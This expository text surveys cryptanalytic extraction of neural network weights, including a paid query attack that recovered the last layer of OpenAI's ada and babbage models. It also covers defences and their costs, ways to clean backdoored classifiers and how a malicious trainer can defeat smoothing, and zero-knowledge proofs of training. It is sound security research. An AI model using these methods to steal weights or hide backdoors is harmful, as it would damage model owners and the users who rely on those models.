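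In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used this geometry to design the first polynomial-time attack that needs only a model's labels. Their test network had 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 weights, and they usually recovered weights to 18 or more bits of precision. The computation took about 16 hours for the weights and 8.5 hours for the signs. However, they took shortcuts that a real attacker could not. They assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers, computed slopes directly from the model, and skipped comparing about a million points with one another, which would have taken weeks.

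The polynomial-time claim also depends on observing every neuron switch on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found neurons in trained networks that are almost always active, and showed that the number of queries needed to see one switch can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Ignoring these neurons makes the copy inaccurate, so the paper gives a method for recovering their combined effect from the next layer.

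In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, then carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. They found the signs by analysing bends they had already collected, which took no further queries. The table compares attacks that started from queries alone.

| Attack | Answers used | Neurons in hidden layers | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
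|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 128 | 3 million | Weights within 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 40, 20 | 370,000 | Weights within 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Liu and colleagues, MNIST | Raw scores | 8 layers of 8 | 300 million | Output within 0.003 per cent on 75 per cent of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Raw scores | 8 layers of 8 | 930 million | Output within 0.04 per cent on 74 per cent of inputs |
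| Ito and colleagues, MNIST | Labels | 4 layers of 16 | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5 per cent of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, MNIST | Labels | 6 layers of 16 | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9 per cent of inputs |

The inputs in the last two rows were random numbers, not images, so the figures do not directly measure how well the copies classify digits. The six-layer network has only about 14,000 weights, so the attack used roughly 7.5 million queries per weight. At a thousand queries a second, the attack would take more than three years.

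### How far this is from a production language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives five reasons why these methods do not scale to commercial chatbots. Language models take words or word fragments, called tokens, as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount. The models also use units other than ReLUs and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle. They are far larger than any network extracted so far, and the services that run them return outputs with limited precision.

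Later work has weakened the second obstacle. Many transformers use smooth units, such as GELU and SiLU, which have no sharp bends. But a smooth neuron v × φ(⟨w, x⟩ + b) still curves, and its matrix of second derivatives is

v × φ″(⟨w, x⟩ + b) × wwᵀ,

where each entry of wwᵀ is a product of two of the neuron's weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measured this curvature in small vision transformers. They targeted the feed-forward blocks, which contain a large share of a transformer's weights. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered the directions of its first-layer weights with an average similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. After they used more queries to fit the block's other weights, a model containing the copied block agreed with the original on more than 92 per cent of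 images.

However, the attacker has to feed chosen numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, which a chatbot's users cannot do. Attention has proved harder still. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover its weights in theory, but describes the setting as simplified and without immediate implications. There are gaps even for image classifiers. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists label-only attacks on networks with max-pooling as an open problem. Max-pooling is a common step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

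### One layer of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got around these obstacles in 2024 by recovering only the last layer. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce one score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. If h were 2 and there were three tokens, every list of scores would be a weighted sum of the same two columns of W, so all the lists would lie in one plane. In general, they lie in a space of h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h lists can find h, the model's width, by counting how many are linearly independent. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

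The same lists also reveal W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. OpenAI's interface did not return complete lists of scores, but users could reconstruct them because it returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models. They found that ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage 2,048. They recovered ada's last layer for $4 and babbage's for $12, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, but agreed not to publish those widths. They estimated that recovering the last layers of these two models would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and did not attempt it.

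OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to other layers. Still, the attack was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer through queries, and almost anyone could afford it.

### Defences and their costs

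Rounding the scores is a simple defence because it hides the small differences that reveal a slope. Suppose the one-neuron network rounds its outputs to whole numbers. Steps of 0.1 from (1, 1) then give 6 and 5 instead of 5.6 and 5.4, so the changes in slope look like 10 and 0. But if the attacker takes steps of 10, the outputs are 65 and 45, which give the correct values of 6 and 4. In a larger network, long steps may cross other neurons' boundaries, so the attacker cannot lengthen them indefinitely.

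Experiments show a similar pattern. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), found that rounding confidence scores to two or three decimal places weakened some of their attacks, but those attacks still did far better than retraining a copy on labels alone. Hasan and Vassilev found that both rounding and random noise greatly reduced what a fixed attack recovered. When the attacker adjusted the step size, the average similarity returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. Enough noise would stop such attacks but make the answers less useful. Returning only labels is even more drastic and would prevent the bank from sending borderline applications for human review.

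A strict limit on queries would stop an attack that needs 106 billion queries, but it might not stop the recovery of ada's last layer, which took fewer than 20 million. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of score-adjusting queries per prompt. The provider would have to record users' queries and, to catch an attacker with many accounts, pool those records, which threatens users' privacy. Removing the score-adjusting feature prevents the attack, but developers use that feature to control a model's output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. Banning requests that combine score adjustments with returned probabilities restricts users less, but only makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

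Another approach is to train a network whose weights are harder to recover. TraintoDefend (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) penalises differences between the weights of selected neurons during training. This was meant to make similar neurons switch on and off together, which would blur the changes in slope. The defence adds no work when the model answers queries, and existing attacks did not succeed against it within 48 hours. Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) that the neurons often still switched separately. The old attacks had failed because their sorting step confused measurements of similar neurons. A better sorting rule raised recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to scale and sign, from 0 to 100 per cent on six small networks.

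Encrypted computation doesn't solve the problem either, because the user still receives the answers from which these attacks work.

### Why a cipher resists chosen queries

The designers of the ciphers that protect web traffic assume that attackers can choose plaintexts, and it took cryptographers decades to learn how to withstand them. They make sure that any change to the input, even of one bit, affects many S-boxes and alters the output in a way that is hard to predict. A ReLU network does the opposite. As Ito and colleagues point out, for a small enough change δ to almost any input x, its output is exactly

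f(x + δ) = f(x) + F δ,

where the matrix F depends only on the region around x. This regularity gives the attacker slopes to measure. Trainers choose weights for accuracy, not to withstand chosen queries, and they could not simply borrow the cipher designers' solution. A classifier that scrambled its answer whenever one pixel changed slightly would keep its weights better hidden, but nobody would want to use it.

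## Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

The bank cannot reliably detect a backdoor in Snoogle's classifier, and further training may not remove a signature backdoor. Regularity in the data may still help the bank get safe answers without knowing whether a backdoor exists.

A cleaning procedure that treats tampered and honestly trained classifiers alike never has to tell them apart. It only has to produce safe answers from either, using fewer resources than training a new model would. Hand washing is similar. People cannot see germs on their hands, so they wash whether or not any are there, since washing removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) credits this comparison to Zamir. Neekon Vafa, a coauthor of the paper, used it again in an MIT lecture, according to Alam and Saalmann's notes, *Backdoors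 in ML* (2026).

### Averaging over noisy copies

The simplest such procedure is randomized smoothing, the vote among noisy copies of an input that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used to certify image classifiers. Suppose M is Snoogle's classifier, x is an application made up of n numbers, and the noise added to each number is normal with standard deviation σ. The winning answer is the label y with the highest value of

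p = Pr[M(x + noise) = y].

This answer stays the same for every input within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. Suppose σ is 0.5. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies get the same answer, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If only 60 per cent agree, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25 and R falls to about 0.13.

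The formula comes from the worst case, in which M's answer changes at a flat boundary and the attacker moves x straight towards it. If a fraction p of the noisy copies falls on the same side as x, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away, and moving x that far ties the vote. The signature backdoor in the greyscale example changes an image by a distance of about 0.06, so smoothing would stop it in both cases.

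A larger σ protects against larger changes but makes the smoothed classifier worse at telling applicants apart. The smoothed classifier is just M when σ is zero, and it gives every applicant the same answer when σ is very large.

Goldwasser and colleagues quantified this trade-off in 2022 for models that output a score between −1 and 1. The bank averages the scores of the noisy copies to estimate the smoothed score. About 1,000 copies are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, regardless of the model's size. Whatever Snoogle has done to M, changing the application by a distance r moves the smoothed score by at most about 3.84r/σ. If the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and applications are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√n to the average error.

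For example, suppose n = 10,000 and L = 0.001. With σ = 1, smoothing adds at most 0.2 to the error, but a change of 0.065 could still move the score by 0.25. To keep a change of 1 from moving the score by more than 0.25, the bank would need σ to be about 15.4. The bound on the added error would then be about 3, which is useless because two scores can't differ by more than 2. The real loss of accuracy may be much smaller, and the bank can measure it on past applications.

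### How an attacker defeats smoothing

Noise ruins an ordinary signature, but Snoogle can protect it with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover damaged data. Suppose the noise flips a fifth of the bits in an image. If Snoogle writes each of the signature's 512 bits in 51 places and the verifier takes a majority vote for each, the chance that at least one bit comes out wrong is below 0.3 per cent. The signature now takes up about 26,000 places, so the image changes much more than it would with an ordinary signature. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore warn that smoothing guarantees nothing if the attacker knows the noise level σ and can make much larger changes without anyone noticing.

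Snoogle can also choose one applicant in advance and corrupt the classifier on every input near hers. Almost all the noisy copies of her application then get the corrupted answer. This makes p close to 1, so the formula certifies the wrong decision over a wide radius. Accuracy tests miss the change because ordinary applications almost never fall in that region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude that smoothing can protect an honestly trained model from adversarial examples but does not effectively defend against a malicious trainer. They add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

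### Replacing one question with random ones

Snoogle can corrupt the area around one application, but corrupting a large share of all inputs would make the classifier visibly inaccurate. A defence that queries M on random inputs, far from the application, will therefore mostly get good answers. The hard part is working out the answer for one input from the answers for others.

Some problems allow this through random self-reduction, which turns any instance into random instances of the same problem. Cryptographers have studied it since the 1980s, and it helps to justify the key agreement that browsers use. Suppose a program could find the secret exponent a from gᵃ for one value in a hundred. Given any other value, an attacker could multiply it by gʳ for a random r, run the program on the product, and subtract r from the result. A few hundred attempts, each with a new r, would probably be enough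 for any a. So if some values are hard to break, nearly all are, and a browser can safely choose its secret at random. In machine learning, a defender can use random self-reduction to turn good answers on most inputs into a good answer on every input.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, and runs it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the most common total over many choices of u is almost certainly correct.

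This relies on the errors being random. The last step always adds two numbers whose total is x + y. A malicious programmer could make the program wrong for every pair with that total, which is only one in every n possible pairs, and the user would never get the right answer for x + y.

Vafa's lecture described a method that also works when an attacker chooses the errors. It comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, where it is called Reed–Muller local decoding. Suppose the true function f is a polynomial in several variables, calculated modulo a prime number. Its total degree d is the largest sum of powers in any term, so xy has degree 2. Snoogle's model M agrees with f on most inputs. To find the value of f at an input x*, the bank proceeds as follows:

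1. It picks a random direction b, with one entry for each variable.
2. It queries M at x* + b, x* + 2b and so on, up to x* + (d + 1)b. These points all lie on a line through x*.
3. It finds the polynomial in t, of degree at most d, that passes through the d + 1 answers. The value of this polynomial at t = 0 is the answer for x*.

Suppose the bank wants the value of f(x, y) = xy + 3 modulo 101 at (4, 7) and happens to pick the direction (2, 5).

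| t | Input queried | xy + 3 | Remainder after division by 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 12) | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | (8, 17) | 139 | 38 |
| 3 | (10, 22) | 223 | 21 |

Along this line, f equals (4 + 2t)(7 + 5t) + 3, which has degree 2 in t. Every polynomial q of degree at most 2 satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). The bank therefore calculates 3 × 75 − 3 × 38 + 21 = 132, which is 31 modulo 101. This is the correct value, since 4 × 7 + 3 = 31. Snoogle might have made M return 90 at (4, 7), but that would not affect the result because the bank never queried that input.

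Each queried point, taken alone, is uniformly random, so it hits a corrupted input with a probability equal to M's error rate. If the error rate is at most

1/(3(d + 1)),

the chance that any of the d + 1 answers is wrong is at most one third. The bank repeats the procedure with new directions and takes the most common result. With 200 repetitions, the result is wrong less than once in 60,000 times.

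In the example, the degree d is 2 and the bound is one ninth, so Snoogle could corrupt 1,133 of the 10,201 possible inputs without changing the result. The bound becomes stricter as d rises. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time satisfies it only if d is at most 2.

The method saves the most work when there are many variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients. Learning them from scratch would take about that many examples, while correcting one answer takes four queries per repetition.

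### Defining a clean answer

The bank needs a definition of "clean" that covers backdoors nobody has invented yet. Alam and Saalmann give one that uses a simulator, an imaginary algorithm that can draw honest examples from the data distribution D but never sees M. A mitigation algorithm can query M and may also draw examples from D. It is secure for D if some simulator exists such that, for every model M with good accuracy:

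- on every input, the mitigation algorithm's answer has almost the same distribution as the simulator's;
- the mitigation algorithm's answers are accurate overall;
- the mitigation algorithm is much more efficient than learning a new model from D.

The simulator has no access to M, so its answers cannot depend on anything Snoogle did. If the bank's answers are almost indistinguishable from the simulator's, they cannot depend much on what Snoogle did either. The proof only requires that the simulator exist, and nobody has to run it. In the polynomial example, the simulator could output f(x*).

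Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues express the same idea through a "canonical" distribution of models that the client would be happy to use, such as those produced by honest training. Cleaning a model to meet this definition removes Snoogle's influence but not every mistake. If honestly trained models tend to misjudge an unusual applicant, the cleaned model may too.

The only requirement on M is accuracy, which the bank can check itself. Estimating an error rate to within ε takes roughly 1/ε² past applications, so estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 10,000. The other assumptions are about the data. The bank must know what kind of function determines the true labels, and Snoogle must not control those labels.

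### What changes over the real numbers

Most models take real numbers as inputs, which causes two problems for the line method. Inputs usually come from a bounded region, and evenly spaced points on a line may fall outside it. Points that stay inside the region can also have the wrong distribution.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and x* is at the centre. A random point in the ball lies within ½ of the centre with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because almost all the volume is near the surface. But a point picked evenly along a radius lies within ½ of the centre half the time. Snoogle could therefore corrupt the whole inner ball without any measurable loss of accuracy, and half of the queries picked along a radius would land in it.

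Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this with correlated sampling. They pick a random point in the region and draw the line from x* through that point to the boundary. They then choose more points on the line, each at a fraction r of the distance from x* to the boundary, with probability proportional to rⁿ⁻¹. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region, although they all lie on the same line from x*.

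The other problem is that a model with real-valued outputs is usually slightly wrong everywhere. The sampled points are close together near the boundary, so small errors in their values can tilt the line and cause a much larger error at x*. For a linear function, the errors can grow by a factor of about n. To guarantee answers within δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to δ/(20n) on most inputs. With n = 100 input variables, guaranteeing a credit score to within 10 points would require a model that is usually accurate to 0.005 points. Even then, Snoogle could choose where the answer falls within the 10-point margin.

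If the noise in the true labels is independent and well behaved, the bank can remove this last freedom. It compares M's outputs with the labels of honest examples, estimates how far Snoogle has shifted them, and subtracts the difference. The corrected answers are exactly right on average, although Snoogle can still make individual answers vary more. The errors grow by less than a factor of n.

Polynomials of higher degree magnify errors far more. With 100 inputs and degree 2, the proof requires M to be about four billion times as accurate as the answers the bank wants. Better analysis might lower this figure, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the bank wants to recover the true value at every input. For example, the function that equals 1 minus the squared distance from the centre of the 100-dimensional ball is below 0.1 on more than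 99 per cent of inputs, so a model that always outputs 0 is accurate to within 0.1 on those inputs. The true value at the centre is 1, but the bank cannot discover this by querying the model.

### Recovering a whole clean model

For some functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1, the bank can produce a clean model instead of correcting answers one at a time. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider functions in which every non-zero weight has size at least τ. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

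The bank first queries M using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool in cryptography, to find the parities with large weights. M is so close to the true function that this list would be the same for any accurate model Snoogle supplied. The bank then discards M and estimates the weight of each listed parity from its own honest examples. The result is almost statistically independent of Snoogle's actions, so even an observer with unlimited computing time could infer almost nothing about them.

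Mitigation can take much less computation than learning the function from scratch. Suppose the labels come from a decision tree of depth 10 on n = 1,024 input variables. A standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes time on the order of n^(log n), or 2¹⁰⁰, while mitigation takes time polynomial in n. However, mitigation requires M to be wrong on at most a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs. Here τ is 1/512, so the limit is one error in about 38 million inputs. For a tree of depth 3, τ is ¼ and the limit is one error in 2,304.

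| True labels are close to | What the bank gets | Accuracy required of M |
|---|---|---|
| A polynomial of degree d, modulo a prime | One exact answer at a time | Wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs |
| A linear function of n real numbers | One answer at a time, to within δ | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One answer at a time, to within δ | Within δ/(4(80nd²)ᵈ) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs |
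| A sum of parities with weights of at least τ | A whole clean model | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs |

In every row, the inputs must also be spread evenly over a known set. This is partly a technical convenience, but some assumption about the data is essential. If the labels follow no pattern, querying M at one input reveals nothing about any other, and the bank learns no more from a query than from another labelled example. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also use an earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no method can beat learning from scratch for every distribution of inputs.

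Their game reverses the one that Christiano and colleagues studied, in which the attacker chose the distribution of inputs and the trigger was drawn at random. Here, the attacker does not control the data distribution but picks the input. This fits the bank example better, because Snoogle's customers decide what to write on their forms.

### Comparing detection with mitigation

A bank that can correct M's answers can also detect wrong ones. If M returns 90 at (4, 7) and the line method returns 31, the bank knows something is wrong with that input. This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, which concern an auditor who has the model but has not seen a triggering input.

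Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when the two abilities go together. In their setting the trainer is honest and the attacker is a user who sends adversarial inputs. There are three rounds:

1. The trainer produces a model f, gives it to the attacker, and may keep some private information.
2. The attacker returns a batch of inputs.
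3. The defender responds. Under defence by detection, it either accepts f's answers or flags the batch as suspicious. Under defence by mitigation, it either gives its own answers or flags the batch.

Both defences require that f be accurate on ordinary inputs and that the defender rarely flag ordinary batches. Detection succeeds if f makes few errors on any batch the defender does not flag. Mitigation succeeds if the defender's own answers contain few errors on any such batch. All parties run in polynomial time, and the paper measures their resources by how many labelled examples they use.

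For classification, detection and mitigation can each be turned into the other. A defender who can detect bad batches can mitigate by returning f's answers along with the flag. A defender who can mitigate can detect bad batches by comparing their own answers with f's and flagging the batch if too many differ. Each input has only one correct label, so if f is wrong and the defender is right, they must disagree. In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved a related result for small changes to inputs, but his conversion was not efficient.

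The second conversion fails for generative models, which produce open-ended output such as text or images. Two good answers to the same prompt can be completely different, so a defender who flagged every disagreement would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection, which proves that no conversion works for every generative task.

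Inputs in this task have levels of difficulty. A valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input of level k + √k or higher, with the square root rounded down. A model needs k different digital signatures to reach level k, and it can get them only from training examples. If the trainer uses 10,000 examples, f can handle inputs up to about level 10,000. An attacker can start with an easy input and keep feeding f's answers back to it. After about 200 rounds, the attacker has an input too hard for f.

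Half of the ordinary inputs in this task are encrypted. The attacker encrypts the hard input too, so a detector cannot tell it from an ordinary one. The defender can still answer it, because the hardest input the attacker can get from f is at about level 10,100. The defender only needs to draw a few hundred new examples and answer with a slightly stronger model that the attacker has never seen. In general, after training on K examples, mitigation needs about √K more, while detection fails with any polynomial number of extra examples.

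The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist. Strongly unforgeable signatures stop the attacker from creating new valid signatures. Short zero-knowledge proofs (zk-SNARKs) show how many signatures were used to make an input without revealing them. Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption lets models compute on encrypted inputs and lets the attacker decrypt only enough to check that f has failed.

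The theorem shows that proving harmful prompts undetectable would not settle whether a company can answer them safely. It doesn't show that chatbots are easier to protect by mitigation, because nobody would want a model for this task except to prove the theorem. The equivalence for classifiers doesn't automatically apply to Snoogle, because Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer.

### Whether real data have the right structure

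The main objection to oblivious defence is that nobody knows whether the data people care about have the structure it needs. Loan applications, for example, are not spread evenly over a ball, because incomes and ages cluster. If repayment were close to a linear function of a hundred numbers, the bank could fit that function itself from a modest number of past loans, so it would have little reason to hire Snoogle. The defence is most valuable where a pattern is simple enough for the defence to exploit but hard to learn, as with the deeper decision trees.

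This approach is harder still to apply to language. To clean a model that classifies messages as threatening or not, a defender would need a rule for working out one message's label from the labels of random, unrelated messages. Polynomials have such a rule because their values along a line constrain one another, but no comparable rule is known for sentences. According to Alam and Saalmann, the 2026 lecture left open whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, and how well this kind of cleaning can work in practice.

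Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest looking for broader families of data with suitable structure. They also suggest reading the model's weights, since their methods all work only by querying it. Another open question from the lecture is whether smoothing and oblivious defence can be combined. Smoothing needs only local regularity, which is more plausible for photographs than a global polynomial structure, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting a whole neighbourhood.

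## Proving that a model was trained and run as promised

Oblivious defence needs data with a structure that real data may lack. Zamir's other suggestion in 2022 was that Snoogle should prove that it did nothing suspicious. Alam and Saalmann describe a version in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the company delivers the model with a proof of its training. For the loan classifier, this would work as follows:

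1. The bank and Snoogle agree on a training program, including all its settings.
2. Snoogle commits to the training data, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The two sides agree on the random numbers that the program will use.
4. Snoogle runs the program and commits to the resulting weights.
5. Snoogle computes a proof that this program, run on these data and random numbers, produces these weights.
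6. The bank checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the training.

If Snoogle hosts the classifier, it can also prove that each answer came from the committed weights, which would prevent it from secretly substituting a cheaper model.

### Fixing the data with a commitment

A commitment lets Snoogle fix its data in advance without revealing it. Snoogle puts the data and a long random string through a hash function and sends the bank the result. Snoogle cannot later present different data, because finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. The random string stops the bank from testing guesses about the data. To open the commitment, Snoogle reveals the data and the string, and the bank recomputes the hash.

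A Merkle tree lets Snoogle open one record at a time. Snoogle hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which serves as the commitment. With 1,048,576 records, this takes 20 rounds of pairing. To open one record, Snoogle sends it with the neighbouring hash from each round. These 20 hashes total 640 bytes if each has 256 bits. The bank uses them to repeat the hashing for that record and compares the result with the commitment.

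### Tossing a coin with someone untrustworthy

Snoogle must not choose the random numbers itself. The random Fourier feature backdoor lies entirely in those numbers, so a proof of training would be valid for the tampered classifier too.

Making Snoogle generate all its numbers from a short random seed doesn't help enough, because it can try many seeds and keep its favourite. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds. By picking the right seed, a trainer could push up to 13.4 per cent of confident predictions to the opposite class. "Confident" here includes any predicted probability outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, so some were close calls.

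The bank could choose the seed, but Snoogle may not trust the bank either. Manuel Blum solved this problem in 1981 for two people who want to toss a coin by telephone. To agree on an 8-bit seed, the two sides do the following:

1. Snoogle picks a random string, say 10110010, and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank picks its own random string, say 01101100, and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle opens its commitment, and the bank checks it.
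4. Both take as the seed the string that has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, here 11011110.

Snoogle fixed its string before seeing the bank's, and the bank chose its string without knowing Snoogle's, so the seed is random if at least one of them picked at random. A real seed would have about 256 bits. Snoogle must also have committed to the data by this point, or it could adjust the data to suit the seed.

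Snoogle still learns the seed first and can refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the result. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can completely prevent this kind of bias. The bank can treat a refusal as a breach of contract, which leaves Snoogle one attempt instead of a thousand.

Tan and colleagues point out that a company with many clients cannot afford to train a new model with each client's random numbers. It could use a public source of randomness, but then everyone has to trust that source. It could also derive the seed by hashing its commitment to the data, but then it could keep changing the random string in the commitment until it got a seed it wanted.

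### Turning a layer into equations

To prove anything about a network, Snoogle must first round the weights and inputs to whole numbers, then write the calculation as equations modulo a large prime p. For a neuron that computes y = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1), the weighted sum needs only one equation, z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.

The ReLU is harder because it involves a comparison. Snoogle adds a number b, meant to be 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative, and eight more numbers c₀ to c₇, which must satisfy

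b(b − 1) = 0,
y = bz,
(2b − 1)z = c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + … + 128c₇,
cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) = 0 for every i.

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the last does the same for each cᵢ, so the right-hand side of the third lies between 0 and 255. If the input is (1, 3), then z is −4. With b = 0, y is 0 and the third equation becomes 4 = 4c₂, which c₂ = 1 satisfies. If Snoogle set b = 1 to make y equal −4, the left-hand side would be −4, which is p − 4 modulo p. That is far above 255, so no choice of c₀ to c₇ can match it.

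More complicated functions would need too many equations of this kind, so provers use a public table of correct input–output pairs and show that every pair in the calculation appears in it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, use tables with 65,536 entries. Suppose s₁, s₂ and so on are Snoogle's secret values, t₁, t₂ and so on are the table's entries, and Snoogle states that it used entry tⱼ mⱼ times. The bank picks a random β, and Snoogle has to show that

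Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ).

If the secret values are 2, 2 and 5, both sides are 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5). If a secret value were missing from the table, the left side would have a term that the right side lacks, and the two sides would be equal for only a few choices of β.

All this applies to the rounded calculation, but most models run on floating-point numbers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, note that existing proofs guarantee nothing directly about the exact output. They designed a proof system, so far only theoretical, in which both sides compute approximately. An honest prover always succeeds if the claimed output is within a small distance of the exact one, and any prover almost always fails if the claimed output is further away than a larger limit.

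### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 how to check a product without recomputing it. Suppose Snoogle claims that AB = C, where

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51),

and semicolons separate the rows. The bank picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and multiplies it by B to get (28, 38). Multiplying that by A gives (104, 236). The bank also multiplies r by C, which gives (104, 239). The results differ, so the claim is false. The last entry of C should have been 50.

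The test works because matrix multiplication is associative, so A(Br) always equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C contains a non-zero entry. For any choice of the other entries of r, only one value of the entry multiplied by this non-zero entry makes the row's product with r zero. If the bank draws each entry of r at random from the p integers modulo a prime p, it therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/p.

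Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes 3n². For n = 4,096, the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million, more than 1,300 times fewer.

The bank could not run this test itself if Snoogle kept the weights secret, but a similar saving is possible inside a proof. Multiplying an a-by-n matrix by an n-by-b matrix in the standard way takes anb multiplications. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proves that the product is correct with a number of equations proportional to an + nb. For 2,048 tokens and a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, anb is about 34 billion and an + nb is about 25 million.

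### From a conversation to a short proof

Freivalds' test is a simple example of checking by random challenge. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover answers a weaker verifier's random challenges. The verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim and almost always rejects a false one. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s.

Many current systems for neural networks use an interactive proof called sumcheck, which verifies the sum of a long list of numbers. Suppose the list consists of the values of

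f(a, b) = 3ab + 2a + 5b + 1

when a and b are each 0 or 1. The values are 1, 6, 3 and 11, and Snoogle claims that they add up to 21. Both sides calculate modulo 101.

1. Snoogle adds up over b only and sends the formula g(a) = 7a + 7. The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = 21.
2. The bank picks a random value for a, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 77. Snoogle must now justify 77 as the sum of f(10, 0) and f(10, 1).
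3. Snoogle sends h(b) = 35b + 21. The bank checks that h(0) + h(1) = 77.
4. The bank picks a random value for b, say 4. It checks that h(4) equals f(10, 4). Both are 161, or 60 modulo 101.

If Snoogle had claimed 22, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the bank's random a, and Snoogle would have to keep lying until the last step exposed it. The chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101 here, and negligible with primes of about 256 bits.

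Each round halves the number of terms. An entry in the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices is a sum of 4,096 terms, so it takes 12 rounds. At the end, the bank needs the value, at one random point, of a polynomial that describes the matrices. Snoogle supplies it by opening a polynomial commitment, which lets a prover reveal single values of a committed polynomial and prove they are right.

The bank's challenges can come from a hash function instead. Snoogle hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge, so it can write out the whole exchange alone and publish it as one file that anyone can check. Snoogle could restart with a different first message if it disliked a challenge, but this would barely help, because each attempt succeeds with negligible probability. Retrying is a bigger risk with training seeds, because a trainer who tries 1,000 of them may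 well find a useful one.

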